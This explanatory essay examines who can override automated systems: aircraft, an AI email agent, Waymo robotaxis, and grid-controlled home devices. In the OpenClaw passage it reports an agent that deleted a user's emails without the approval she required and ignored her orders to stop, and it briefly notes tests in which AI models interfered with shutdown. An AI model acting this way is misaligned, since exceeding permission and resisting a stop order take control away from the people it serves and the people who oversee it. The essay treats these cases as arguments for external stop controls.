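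The day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, but they used the cut-out switches and landed safely. A third pilot happened to be travelling in the cockpit and was free to think about the problem. The next day's crew had no third pilot. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, but neither pilot used the switches, and all 189 people on board died.

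The second aircraft crashed, killing 157 people, even though Boeing and the US aviation regulator had told airlines after the Lion Air crash to use the cut-out procedure. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used it about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. By then the tail surface was badly out of position and the aircraft was flying fast, so the force of the air made the hand wheel too hard to turn. The pilots appear to have switched the electric motor back on for help, which let MCAS push the nose down again.

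American and French investigators thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. That criticism seems fair, because a slower aircraft would have been easier to control. But people make this sort of mistake when several alarms are sounding, and a safety assessment should have allowed for it. The override worked only for a short time, and it was harder to use in the conditions that made it necessary.

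Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and never push harder than the pilots could pull. Regulators also required simulator training. These changes support the view that design and training can restore a human check, but the most important ones made pilots less likely to need to override MCAS.

### Stopping an AI agent

AI agents that act for their users can cause similar problems at home. OpenClaw is a free program that runs an agent on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on social media what happened when she connected it to her email. She had told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails anyway. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried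 on, and she had to run to the computer to end the program.

She said she had come to trust the agent after it worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, as the radiologists had after the first ten mammograms. Her real inbox was much larger, and she thought the agent had lost her instruction to wait when it condensed its record of the conversation to save space. This is one person's diagnosis of one incident. She called her own part in it a beginner's mistake, but she made it despite working professionally on controlling AI.

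Yue had the authority to stop the agent, could see what it was doing and reacted while there were still emails to save. But she had no stop control that worked from where she was. Her order to stop, like her original instruction to ask first, was just another message for the agent to interpret. In some controlled tests, AI models have interfered with being shut down, but the situations were artificial and can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

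An agent's stop control should therefore not rely on the agent to stop itself. For example, a button on the user's phone could end the program or cancel its access to the email account, whatever the model was doing. Checks that the user has approved an action in advance also need to run outside the language model, as permission checks do in Haddadi's smart-home prototype. An email service could likewise refuse to delete more than a few messages until the user confirmed, and keep deleted messages for a month in case the user had approved without looking.

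## Who can override a car without a driver

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself with nobody at the wheel. A police officer who holds up a hand to one is in much the same position as Yue messaging her email agent, because the order works only if the software notices it and interprets it correctly. Driver takeover times don't matter here because there is no driver, but several people can still give the car orders. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States and is the best-documented example.

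| Who gives the order | What they can make the car do | What the order depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Change destination, or pull over and end the ride | The software finding a place it rates as safe to stop |
| Remote assistant | Proceed, wait or take another route when the software is unsure | A working connection, a free assistant and software that accepts the advice |
| Police officer or firefighter | Stop, wait or turn, by hand signal | The software recognising the signal and continuing to act on it |
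| City emergency official | Leave or avoid an emergency area (in California, since July 2026) | The company passing the order to its fleet |
| State or federal regulator | Stay off certain roads, or off the road altogether | Evidence, legal procedure and the company changing its software |

The people closest to a driverless car have the least power over it. A passenger who sees danger ahead can only make a request, while a regulator can keep thousands of cars off a type of road, though it may take months to act.

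In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding home to San Francisco when their Waymo sped through a freeway construction zone with police chasing it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood, and Waymo gave him three free rides.

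Giving passengers a brake pedal might not be an improvement. A drunk or frightened passenger could stop the car in a fast lane, and an abrupt stop in a construction zone might be as dangerous as driving on. Limiting passengers to requesting a stop could be reasonable, but only if someone else can intervene in time.

### What remote assistants do

When a Waymo robotaxi cannot interpret a situation, a remote assistant usually answers questions rather than driving the car. The car sends pictures of its surroundings with a question, such as whether a lane is closed. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the software on board continues to steer and brake. Some other companies have remote workers who drive the cars.

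This is safer in one respect, because video takes time to reach the assistant and the connection can fail, so a car that needed someone far away to brake for a child would be dangerous. But it also means that the assistant can only give advice, which the software can reject, so the assistant can't override the car. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raises the possibility that a car might reject everything its assistant recommends. Rejecting advice protects people when the assistant has misread the scene, but when the software is wrong, the car stays where it is.

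### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut off power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car by hand, and the city's emergency crews did this at least twice. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

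Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it may occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is making the safest choice. In a statement that Smith quotes, Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It said the outage had caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the resulting backlog had delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

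The 7,000 crossings show that the cars often crossed successfully, but Waymo did not say how many attempts failed. If each of the 1,500 stalled cars had stalled at one signal, more than one approach in six would have ended in a stall. This is a rough guess, because some cars may have stalled more than once and others were probably stuck behind another vehicle.

Before Waymo published its account, Smith had suggested three explanations. The power cut might have disabled the wireless network, the cars might have rejected their assistants' advice, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's statement fits the third explanation best, though a shortage of assistants would look much the same. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car could therefore remain stuck after an assistant answered its question, because the car in front was still waiting for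 an answer. Clearing such a jam requires someone to decide which car to help first, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately.

Stopping was also a poor safe state for a car in a traffic lane. Engineers call an automated car's safe state a "minimal risk condition", and Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation that still relies on a person to take over.

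### Why a small team is enough until it isn't

Some invented figures show how quickly remote assistance can become overloaded. The number of assistants busy at any moment is:

**assistants busy = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per answer ÷ 60**

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road. Each car sends a help request once every two hours, and an assistant takes one minute to answer it. The company receives 500 requests an hour, which take 500 minutes to answer, so about 8 assistants are busy at a time. A cautious manager might put 20 on duty.

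If the lights fail and every car needs help ten times an hour, the work adds up to 10,000 minutes an hour. That would keep about 167 assistants busy, but the company still has only 20.

The shortage would leave about 900 of the 1,000 cars stationary at any moment. With enough assistants, a car that makes ten requests an hour would drive for five minutes between requests and spend one minute getting each answer. But 20 assistants can give only 20 answers a minute, so if the cars take turns, each gets an answer once every 50 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving, one getting its answer and 44 waiting in the road.

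Doubling the number of assistants to 40 would get about 200 cars moving, but most of the fleet would still block the streets. The company could get far more cars moving by changing the software so that they could cross nine out of ten dark junctions without an assistant's help. Each car would then need help once an hour, and about 17 assistants could keep up. This would remove a human check, so it is only safe if the software handles those junctions correctly.

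The underlying problem is that a blackout makes all the cars request help at once. On an ordinary day, cars run into unrelated problems, such as a blocked lane or an odd junction, so their requests are spread out and a small team can handle them. How well that team copes on ordinary days is therefore very weak evidence of how well the company will cope with an earthquake.

On 2 March 2026 a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo about the blackout. Waymo apologised and said it had adjusted its software, given its emergency hotline staff more training and created a system to prioritise problems. But SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when the company would increase its capacity. In February, however, Waymo had told Senator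 Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. If each answer took one minute, they could handle 1.4 requests per car per hour. That may be plenty for a normal day, but it would be far too few for the hypothetical blackout. Waymo's figures also don't show how many assistants San Francisco's cars could call on during the evening of the real one.

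City officials also complained that Waymo had been slow to answer them, taking almost an hour in one case. Both sides agreed that the city's emergency crews were moving too many stalled cars. Smith says those crews are effectively subsidising the companies. Nobody had asked the city whether it wanted to provide this service, and during a fire it needed its firefighters for more important work.

### An officer's order that lapsed

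On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car approached a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car drove into it and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* takes this account from Waymo's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency.

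Waymo concluded that its software did not adequately retain an officer's instruction while something blocked the view, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The company linked only one collision to this fault.

The car had recognised the officer's signal to stop, but Waymo's software also needed a rule that such an order lasts until someone cancels it, as with a factory's emergency stop button. Under that rule, the car would wait for a new signal even if it could no longer see the officer.

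Waymo had already faced a similar problem with school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo admitted that some of its cars had stopped or begun to stop for a bus, then moved off before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. The cause may have differed from that of the earlier problem, since the bus could have been in full view. Waymo updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

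The correction for hand signals was slow too. Waymo began sending it to the cars in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) attributes part of the delay in publishing the paperwork to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

Deciding whose signals a car should obey is harder. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person waving a robotaxi through a red light isn't a police officer. A car that obeys anyone in a reflective jacket would be easy to hijack or trap, but one that requires proof of identity might ignore a passer-by warning drivers about a crash. Human drivers can't check an officer's identity from behind the wheel either, so they judge by the uniform, the situation and what the person wants them to do.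 A sensible rule would be for the car to stop for almost anyone, as long as stopping is safe, but to require much better evidence of authority before breaking a traffic rule.

### California's freeway ban

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By May 2026, six of its cars had missed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and driven into freeway construction zones, and another seven had entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco area. Waymo paused its freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars. In the amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company gave two possible causes. The software might fail to recognise a construction zone, or it might drive the car in among road workers because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

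Waymo returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026), but the corrections weren't good enough. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear the road ahead. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he moved to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police when he first encountered one.

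On 6 November Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to keep them away from closed lanes. Three more cars entered a coned-off construction zone on 9 November, so the company added further restrictions over the next two days. A narrow limit like the first one works only if the company or the car knows which lanes are closed, and that knowledge had been missing. Keeping the cars off freeways altogether doesn't require it.

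The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed that broader limit on 11 November by changing Waymo's permit. It ruled that the company's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the agency noted that the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective action after May. The order bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state but doesn't affect city streets.

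Waymo suspended its commercial freeway rides in other states on the same day, although the DMV has no authority there. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes an email in which the company said it would continue freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each covering the same 4,488 cars, apparently its entire driverless fleet. Waymo owns all the cars, so no customer had to return one. The two recalls stood at different stages at the end of November:

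| | Closed freeway lanes | Hand signals |
|---|---|---|
| Recall number | 26E086000 | 26E087000 |
| Incidents | Eight from 1 October to 6 November, then three on 9 November | The collision on 8 May |
| Collisions Waymo reported | None | One |
| Remedy | Cars stay off freeways while Waymo develops a permanent correction | Waymo completed a software update on 6 November |

Rivers (2026) confirmed on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that Waymo was still working on the freeway remedy. California's ban remains in force until the company shows the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways.

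Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and welcomed it, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He also thought it would hurt Waymo's business, mainly because passengers want to reach airports quickly. That cost is real, but the DMV's remedy was fairly precise because it removed the cars from the roads where they had repeatedly failed and left them running where they had done better.

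### What a city can order

San Francisco's supervisors could question Waymo about the blackout, but they couldn't suspend its service. California regulates robotaxis through two state agencies. The DMV approves the roads and conditions in which the cars may drive themselves, and the Public Utilities Commission oversees the passenger service. For example, in *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asks the Commission to approve a new passenger safety plan after the DMV expanded the company's operating area. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Dave Cortese, a state senator from Santa Clara County, objects that local officials have no such powers.

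There are good reasons for this arrangement. A robotaxi may cross several cities in an hour, and a service would be hard to run under different driving rules in each. A council might also ban robotaxis to protect local taxi drivers. But the city's firefighters are the ones who find a car blocking the road, so the city needs at least some power in emergencies.

Since 1 July 2026, a California law, Assembly Bill 1777, has let emergency officials send robotaxi companies an "emergency geofencing message", which marks out an area on a map. Within two minutes of receiving it, a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The law also requires companies to staff an emergency telephone line at all times and to equip each driverless car so that emergency workers beside it can talk to a person at the company. State regulations adopted in 2026 require companies to answer emergency officials'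 calls within 30 seconds. If a car breaks a traffic law, the police can send the company a notice of noncompliance, since there is no driver to ticket.

The geofencing message solves the problem of the impostor in the reflective jacket because it comes through an official channel. On 20 December 2025, it would have helped keep more cars from driving towards the burning substation. It would have helped less with those already stalled there, since a car waiting for an assistant's answer can't leave. The law sets a deadline for the company to send the instruction but doesn't set one for the cars to leave.

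A two-minute deadline is also long for a freeway, where a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3.6 kilometres in that time. A traffic break moves along the road, so a fixed area on a map would soon be out of date. Robotaxis therefore still have to understand flashing lights and hand signals.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives local authorities more say before a service starts. To get a permit under the act for a driverless service resembling a taxi, a company needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The government must also consult the emergency services and road authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially. For journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, the act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Such an operator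 would find it hard to argue that the fire brigade was responsible for dealing with a 40-minute blockage.

Much of this still depends on later regulations. The government has been aiming to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with small pilots earlier. A British city could demand proof that a company can handle a blackout before giving its consent, but that consent wouldn't give the city a way to move a car during a blackout.

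On 31 March 2026, around a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, stranding some passengers in traffic. The local police blamed a system failure. The authorities then reportedly stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, which kept companies from expanding their fleets. The permit freeze limits how many cars can fail together, but it doesn't give people on the street a better way to move them.

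The Wuhan stoppage seems to have begun inside the company's system, while San Francisco's began with a power cut. Regulators should therefore make companies show what their cars do when traffic lights, the network or the company's servers fail. The test should also measure how long it takes to clear the road, because a car that stops safely may still block an ambulance.

### Safer on average, and still disobedient

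Waymo defends its record by claiming 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. These are the company's own figures, and there is less independent evidence. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had also put more cars on the road. A falling rate doesn't by itself show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

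A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars and human-driven vehicles. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo employees helped write the study, so it isn't fully independent, but insurers lose money if they misjudge such risks.

Raw crash totals can also make a company's cars look more dangerous than they are. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 crashes on California's autonomous vehicle dashboard in 2026. But Waymo runs most of the state's robotaxis, and the total doesn't account for mileage or fault.

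The evidence is weakest for deaths and for freeways. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so at that rate even a few hundred million miles of robotaxi driving would involve only a handful of deaths. The Swiss Re study also predates Waymo's public freeway service. If robotaxis are safer than people on freeways as well, the ban could cause some crashes by sending passengers back to human drivers. Nobody has yet published enough evidence to show that they are, and road workers would bear much of the risk while Waymo collected that evidence.

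Still, Waymo's cars probably crash less often than human drivers on city streets. This is compatible with everything that went wrong in 2025 and 2026, because crash rates hardly measure obedience. The eleven closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, and a car can delay an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything.

Suppose a robotaxi meets an officer directing traffic once every 10,000 miles and wrongly drives on one time in 100. That is one failure per million miles. If one failure in ten led to a collision, the cars would have one extra crash every 10 million miles, which would barely show in the overall crash rate. But an officer who directed 100 robotaxis during a shift could expect one of them to drive on against her signals.

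Companies should therefore report how often their cars meet a police officer's signal, a closed lane or a stopped school bus, and how often the cars respond correctly. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a local television station that the data show automated vehicles are safer than human drivers but that they often "can't understand context". Crash figures support the safety claim fairly well, but regulators need separate figures to judge how well the cars understand context.

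## When orders conflict: home energy devices and shared control

Everyone agrees that a robotaxi should stop when a police officer signals it to, even if its software fails to obey. It is harder to settle whose order a home energy device should follow when orders conflict. On a hot afternoon, a resident might turn up the air conditioning just as the electricity company turns it down to prevent a blackout. Both have legitimate authority over the thermostat, because the resident paid for it and lives in the house, while the company has to supply the whole city.

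The company's command is an example of demand response, which means getting customers to use less electricity, or use it later, when supply is short. Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. Companies traditionally matched them by running more power stations, but they can't increase wind or solar power on demand, and heat pumps and electric cars are adding to demand. Companies can reduce demand by asking customers to cut back, charging higher prices at peak times, or sending commands that make devices use less, but an owner's override can undo only the commands.

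Each resident's override is practically harmless on its own. Suppose a company saves 55 megawatts (MW) by switching off 22,000 air conditioners that each draw 2.5 kilowatts (kW). If one resident switches hers back on, the company loses less than a twenty-thousandth of the saving, but if they all do, it loses the whole saving and may have to cut power to whole neighbourhoods.

### Locked thermostats in Colorado

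On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 customers in Colorado out of their thermostats for several hours. According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, an unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy air conditioner use. Tony Talarico tried to cool his partner's home when it was about 90°F (32°C) outside, but the thermostat was locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

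All of them were in the AC Rewards scheme, which paid $100 for joining and $25 a year. Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, pointed out that the scheme was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control. He also said this was the first time in six years that customers had been unable to override that control. Talarico was used to overriding such messages and said he'd had no idea that Xcel could lock him out.

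The customers' consent is a weaker defence than it sounds, because after six years of working overrides they had come to expect one. Google and Xcel have also advertised the scheme with promises that are hard to reconcile with a lockout. In 2024, Google's page about the scheme told Xcel customers with Nest thermostats that "you will always remain in control". In August 2026, Xcel's enrolment page promised that they could "opt out of any event, any time". If Xcel still makes an exception for emergencies, it should say so next to that promise.

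The burden also fell on very few people. KNSI (2022) reported that roughly 45,600 customers had enrolled, so Xcel locked out about half of them. Xcel had 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado, according to Boston 25 News, so about 1.7% of its customers there gave up control to protect everyone's supply. They were still better off than in a blackout, which would have stopped their air conditioners completely. But a rule that released the lock when a home became too hot would have protected them better than $25 a year.

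### A guaranteed minimum in Germany

In Germany, the cables and transformer serving a street may be too small for every house to charge a car at once, even when the country has plenty of power. The German energy agency dena (2024) argues that connecting new heat pumps and chargers can't wait until operators have expanded these local networks. Section 14a of the country's Energy Industry Act therefore bars operators from refusing or delaying a connection because the local network is full. In return, owners have to accept temporary limits on how much power the devices draw.

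Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, set out the detailed rules in its *Festlegung zur Durchführung der netzorientierten Steuerung von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen und steuerbaren Netzanschlüssen* (2023). They cover private car chargers, heat pumps, cooling systems and batteries that can draw more than 4.2 kW and began operating after 2023. Participation is compulsory, with a few exceptions, such as chargers for emergency services. If the local network is in danger, the network operator must reduce the power these devices draw, but only as far and for as long as necessary. It must base that decision on current measurements from the network.

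The owner can't override the limit but always keeps a minimum supply of power, which is 4.2 kW for most devices that the operator controls individually. Heat pumps and cooling systems above 11 kW keep 40% of their connected power. The consumer advice organisation Verbraucherzentrale (2024) estimates that two hours of charging at the minimum is usually enough for about 50 kilometres of driving, and says that heat pumps can keep running at reduced power.

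A household can instead have the operator set one limit for all its controllable devices together. If none of them is a heat pump or cooling system above 11 kW, the minimum is:

**minimum = 4.2 kW + (number of devices − 1) × factor × 4.2 kW**

The factor is 0.8 for two devices and falls as the number rises, because devices rarely all need full power at once. A home with a car charger and a small heat pump therefore keeps 7.56 kW. The residents can divide this as they like, and on a mild evening could give nearly all of it to the car. The operator protects its transformer without deciding whether the car or the heating matters more.

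A guaranteed minimum also limits how much overload the operator can prevent. Suppose a transformer has 300 kW to spare for chargers, and 50 houses each have an 11 kW charger. The cars could draw 550 kW together, but limiting each charger to the minimum reduces this to 210 kW, which fits. With 80 houses, the minimum adds up to 336 kW, which is more than the transformer can spare. The guarantee therefore depends on the operator expanding the network. If an operator expects to keep limiting devices in an area, the rules require it to include this in its planning and to look for a remedy promptly.

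Consumer groups worried more about how long the limits would last. Consentec (2022), a consultancy working for the consumer federation vzbv, broadly welcomed the plan but objected that it put no cap on the hours per day. The final rules still don't cap the duration of limits based on measurements. Operators that can't yet measure their networks may use preventive limits until the end of 2028, for at most two hours a day, which could add up to 730 hours a year, and for at most 24 months in any area. In *Regelungen und Netzentgelte für steuerbare Verbrauchseinrichtungen angemessen ausgestalten* (2023), vzbv had asked for a yearly cap as well. This was reasonable, because a limit that is tolerable on a few winter evenings is much more of a burden every day.

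Owners benefit in return, since the special rules for these devices are one reason electricity for heat pumps can cost less than 22 cents per kilowatt-hour (*Wärmepumpenstrom unter 22 Cent*, 2026). But consumers dislike this interference with their freedom to decide, according to a white paper summarised by the science news service idw. Enforcement is also incomplete, as many installers still struggle to prove that a device can receive the operator's commands, partly because the necessary meter or control box is often missing (*EEBus Initiative und ZVEH bieten neues Handwerkertool für Nachweis der Steuerbarkeit*, pv magazine, 2026).

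### The owner's override in the UK

In the UK, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require home car chargers to be able to take part in demand response, but owners must be able to override it. The one exception is that a charger must refuse an override that might endanger someone's health or safety. Chargers come with default charging hours that avoid the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Owners can accept, change or remove these hours when they first use the charger.

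Even good defaults can cause a surge in demand. If 1,000 chargers of 7 kW each all start at ten o'clock, demand jumps by 7 MW. The regulations therefore require each charger to wait for a random time of up to ten minutes, so that demand rises by about 12 kW per second on average. Owners can cancel the delay, but most won't notice a ten-minute wait while they are asleep, and it won't matter if a few cancel.

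| | Colorado's scheme in 2022 | Germany's section 14a | UK charger rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Customers who sign up | Most owners of new devices above 4.2 kW | Owners who choose to |
| Can the owner override? | Usually, but not in an energy emergency | No | Yes, unless it might endanger someone |
| What the owner keeps | A temperature the company sets | A guaranteed minimum of power | Normal charging on request |
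| What the owner gets | $100 for joining and $25 a year | Cheaper electricity and a prompt connection | Whatever the supplier offers |

### How often people override

The UK's approach works only if most owners leave the automatic settings alone. A field experiment with a large Canadian electricity company suggests they would. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, compared three ways of reducing electricity use at peak times.

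| Programme | Households | Who reduced the electricity use | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 177 | The company, unless the household opted out in an app | 26.3% |
| Tech | 184 | The household, using remote controls in the app | 4.8% |
| Manual | 242 | The household, by hand | 5.3% |

The experiment ran from February 2022 to June 2023. In most months, each household had three or four peak events, each lasting three hours on a weekday morning or evening. Households received notice 21 hours and two hours before each event, and earned between one and three Canadian dollars if they cut their consumption enough. The researchers gave every household its own random schedule so they could compare its consumption during events with its consumption at other times.

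The Central and Tech households had the same equipment on their electric heaters, hot water tanks or car chargers. The only important difference was what happened if they did nothing. Central households had to press a button to stop the reduction, while Tech households had to press one to start it. On event days when households didn't open the app, Central households cut their use by about 22%, compared with 2% for Tech households.

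Households under central control overrode the company in only 4% of cases, counting each connected device at each event. Being able to override freely therefore didn't erase the energy savings from central control. If all devices saved the same amount, households would have to opt out about 81% of them before central control saved no more than asking people to act by hand.

An emergency would be a harder test than the experiment, which gave each household its own schedule and so never tested all of them on the same very hot or cold day. About 90% of the overrides involved thermostats, since people hardly notice when a water tank heats up an hour later. A scheme that controls only air conditioning, as in Colorado, would probably have more overrides, and they would come when the company most needed to reduce demand. Offering more money on the day might not help much, because Bailey and colleagues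 doubled the top reward to six dollars on some evenings without any measurable effect.

A company can prepare for overrides by enrolling more people than it needs:

**households needed = reduction needed ÷ (saving per household × share who don't override)**

Suppose a utility needs to save 40 MW and each household saves 2.5 kW. If a lockout prevents overrides, the utility needs 16,000 households. If 4% override, it needs about 16,700, and if 40% override on a very bad afternoon, it needs about 26,700. Keeping the override available on the day people most want it would therefore take about 10,700 more households than a lockout in the worst case. At Colorado's rates, they would cost about $1.1 million to sign up and $270,000 a year after that.

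Recruiting those extra households may be harder than paying them. Only 42% of the Canadian households invited to the Central programme ended up in it, partly because some installations failed. *Paternalism, Autonomy, or Both?* (2021) reports a Japanese field experiment from the summer of 2020 in which one group of households had to apply before they could earn rewards for saving electricity. Of the 807 households in that group, 300 (37%) applied. Both schemes lost many more households at enrolment than the Canadian one later lost to overrides. Germany avoids this problem by making participation compulsory, which is easier to justify because it also guarantees a minimum.

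Prices can work better than the Canadian results suggest. Utility Dive describes an experiment in a Texas test neighbourhood where higher prices at critical times reduced consumption by 14%, without the company controlling any devices. People in a test neighbourhood may pay more attention to energy than most, but the result is a good reason to try prices before lockouts.

Central control can also cause a surge in demand when it ends. After the Canadian events, the water tanks, heaters and cars all started drawing power again, and consumption jumped above its normal level. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the company could stagger the restart, and the German rules already require a gradual return to normal. *Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (2026) describes a pilot in 22 homes that sent separate commands to each heat pump and water heater.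 The older system, ripple control, blocks whole groups of devices at once. Individual commands let an operator stagger the restart and spread the inconvenience across households.

### An order of precedence

These cases suggest a general order for deciding which command a device should follow:

1. Preventing immediate danger to someone's life or health.
2. A guaranteed minimum for the people in the home, such as enough heating and a door that opens from the inside.
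3. Temporary limits that protect other people's supply or safety.
4. The occupants' ordinary preferences.
5. The commercial preferences of manufacturers, electricity suppliers and other companies.

The guaranteed minimum comes before collective limits because otherwise a small group could have to bear an unlimited burden for everyone else. Collective limits come before ordinary preferences because a blackout could harm people who need electricity far more than the resident needs a cooler living room. Commercial preferences come last because a company can usually make up for a lost saving with money.

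Under German law, a network operator's power limits already take priority over commercial commands. If a supplier wants a heat pump to run because electricity is cheap, but the network operator has limited its power, the Bundesnetzagentur requires the device to obey the operator as far as the two commands conflict. Solarserver's *Kiwigrid erweitert intelligente Wärmepumpensteuerung für Energiemanagement* (2026) describes a commercial product that, by the company's own account, can make a heat pump run harder when power is cheap or solar output is high, but gives priority to the operator's signal to reduce power.

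For a device that can vary its power, the middle of the order comes down to a short formula:

**power allowed = the smaller of (what the occupant wants) and (the larger of the guaranteed minimum and the collective limit)**

A resident who wants 11 kW for her car gets the 4.2 kW minimum if the operator can spare only 3 kW. If she wants 2 kW, she gets 2 kW.

The UK lets an owner override demand response for any reason. This doesn't contradict the order above, because when only 4% of people override, their choices don't threaten anyone's supply. A collective limit should outrank an occupant's preference only when too many overrides would cause harm. The operator should have to show this with measurements, as in Germany, and announce the limit while it is in force.

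The limit should also be no broader than its purpose. VDE FNN, a German association of network engineers, points out that only the power passing through a home's grid connection affects the network. A household that charges its car from its own solar panels therefore doesn't need to charge more slowly. But a separate VDE FNN paper explains that when the operator limits each device directly, the limit doesn't account for the solar power. VDE FNN also warns that one property can have several sets of rules, with different people responsible for them. Someone has to program the rules' order of priority into the equipment beforehand, because the devices have to respond before the parties could settle a disagreement.

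### A medical device during a shortage

Suppose a man with lung disease uses an oxygen concentrator at home, and the grid is short of power. The machine draws only a few hundred watts, and Germany's section 14a doesn't cover it. The main danger to him is a blackout, so the collective limit on his neighbours' air conditioners helps keep him alive. Preventing danger to life can therefore be a reason to refuse an override as well as to allow one.

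Suppose his neighbour has an illness that makes heat dangerous, and the electricity company has locked her thermostat. She needs her air conditioner for the same reason he needs his concentrator. If 2% of the 22,000 households have a similar need, exempting them would lose the company 1.1 of its 55 MW, which it can easily do without.

A medical exemption has to work at once, because an ill person may not have time to send a doctor's letter. A thermostat could have a medical option that releases the lock immediately and notifies the company, which could ask for evidence afterwards. Some healthy people would abuse it, but the company can plan for that by enrolling extra households, and some cheating is better than leaving an ill person in a dangerously hot home. Colorado's scheme could have included such an option without giving up its emergency powers.

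Germany's rules have no exemption for ill people at home, who have to rely on the guaranteed minimum. A minimum in kilowatts is imperfect, because a badly insulated house needs much more power to stay warm. A minimum temperature would track the danger more closely, but the operator would then need information from inside the home. A better design would have the thermostat check the temperature itself and lift the limit if the home gets too cold, without sending anyone the readings.

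None of this helps if the whole street loses power. In the UK, network operators keep a Priority Services Register of customers who may need extra help in a power cut, but registration doesn't guarantee their supply. The man with the concentrator still needs a battery or a spare oxygen cylinder.

### Police at a smart lock

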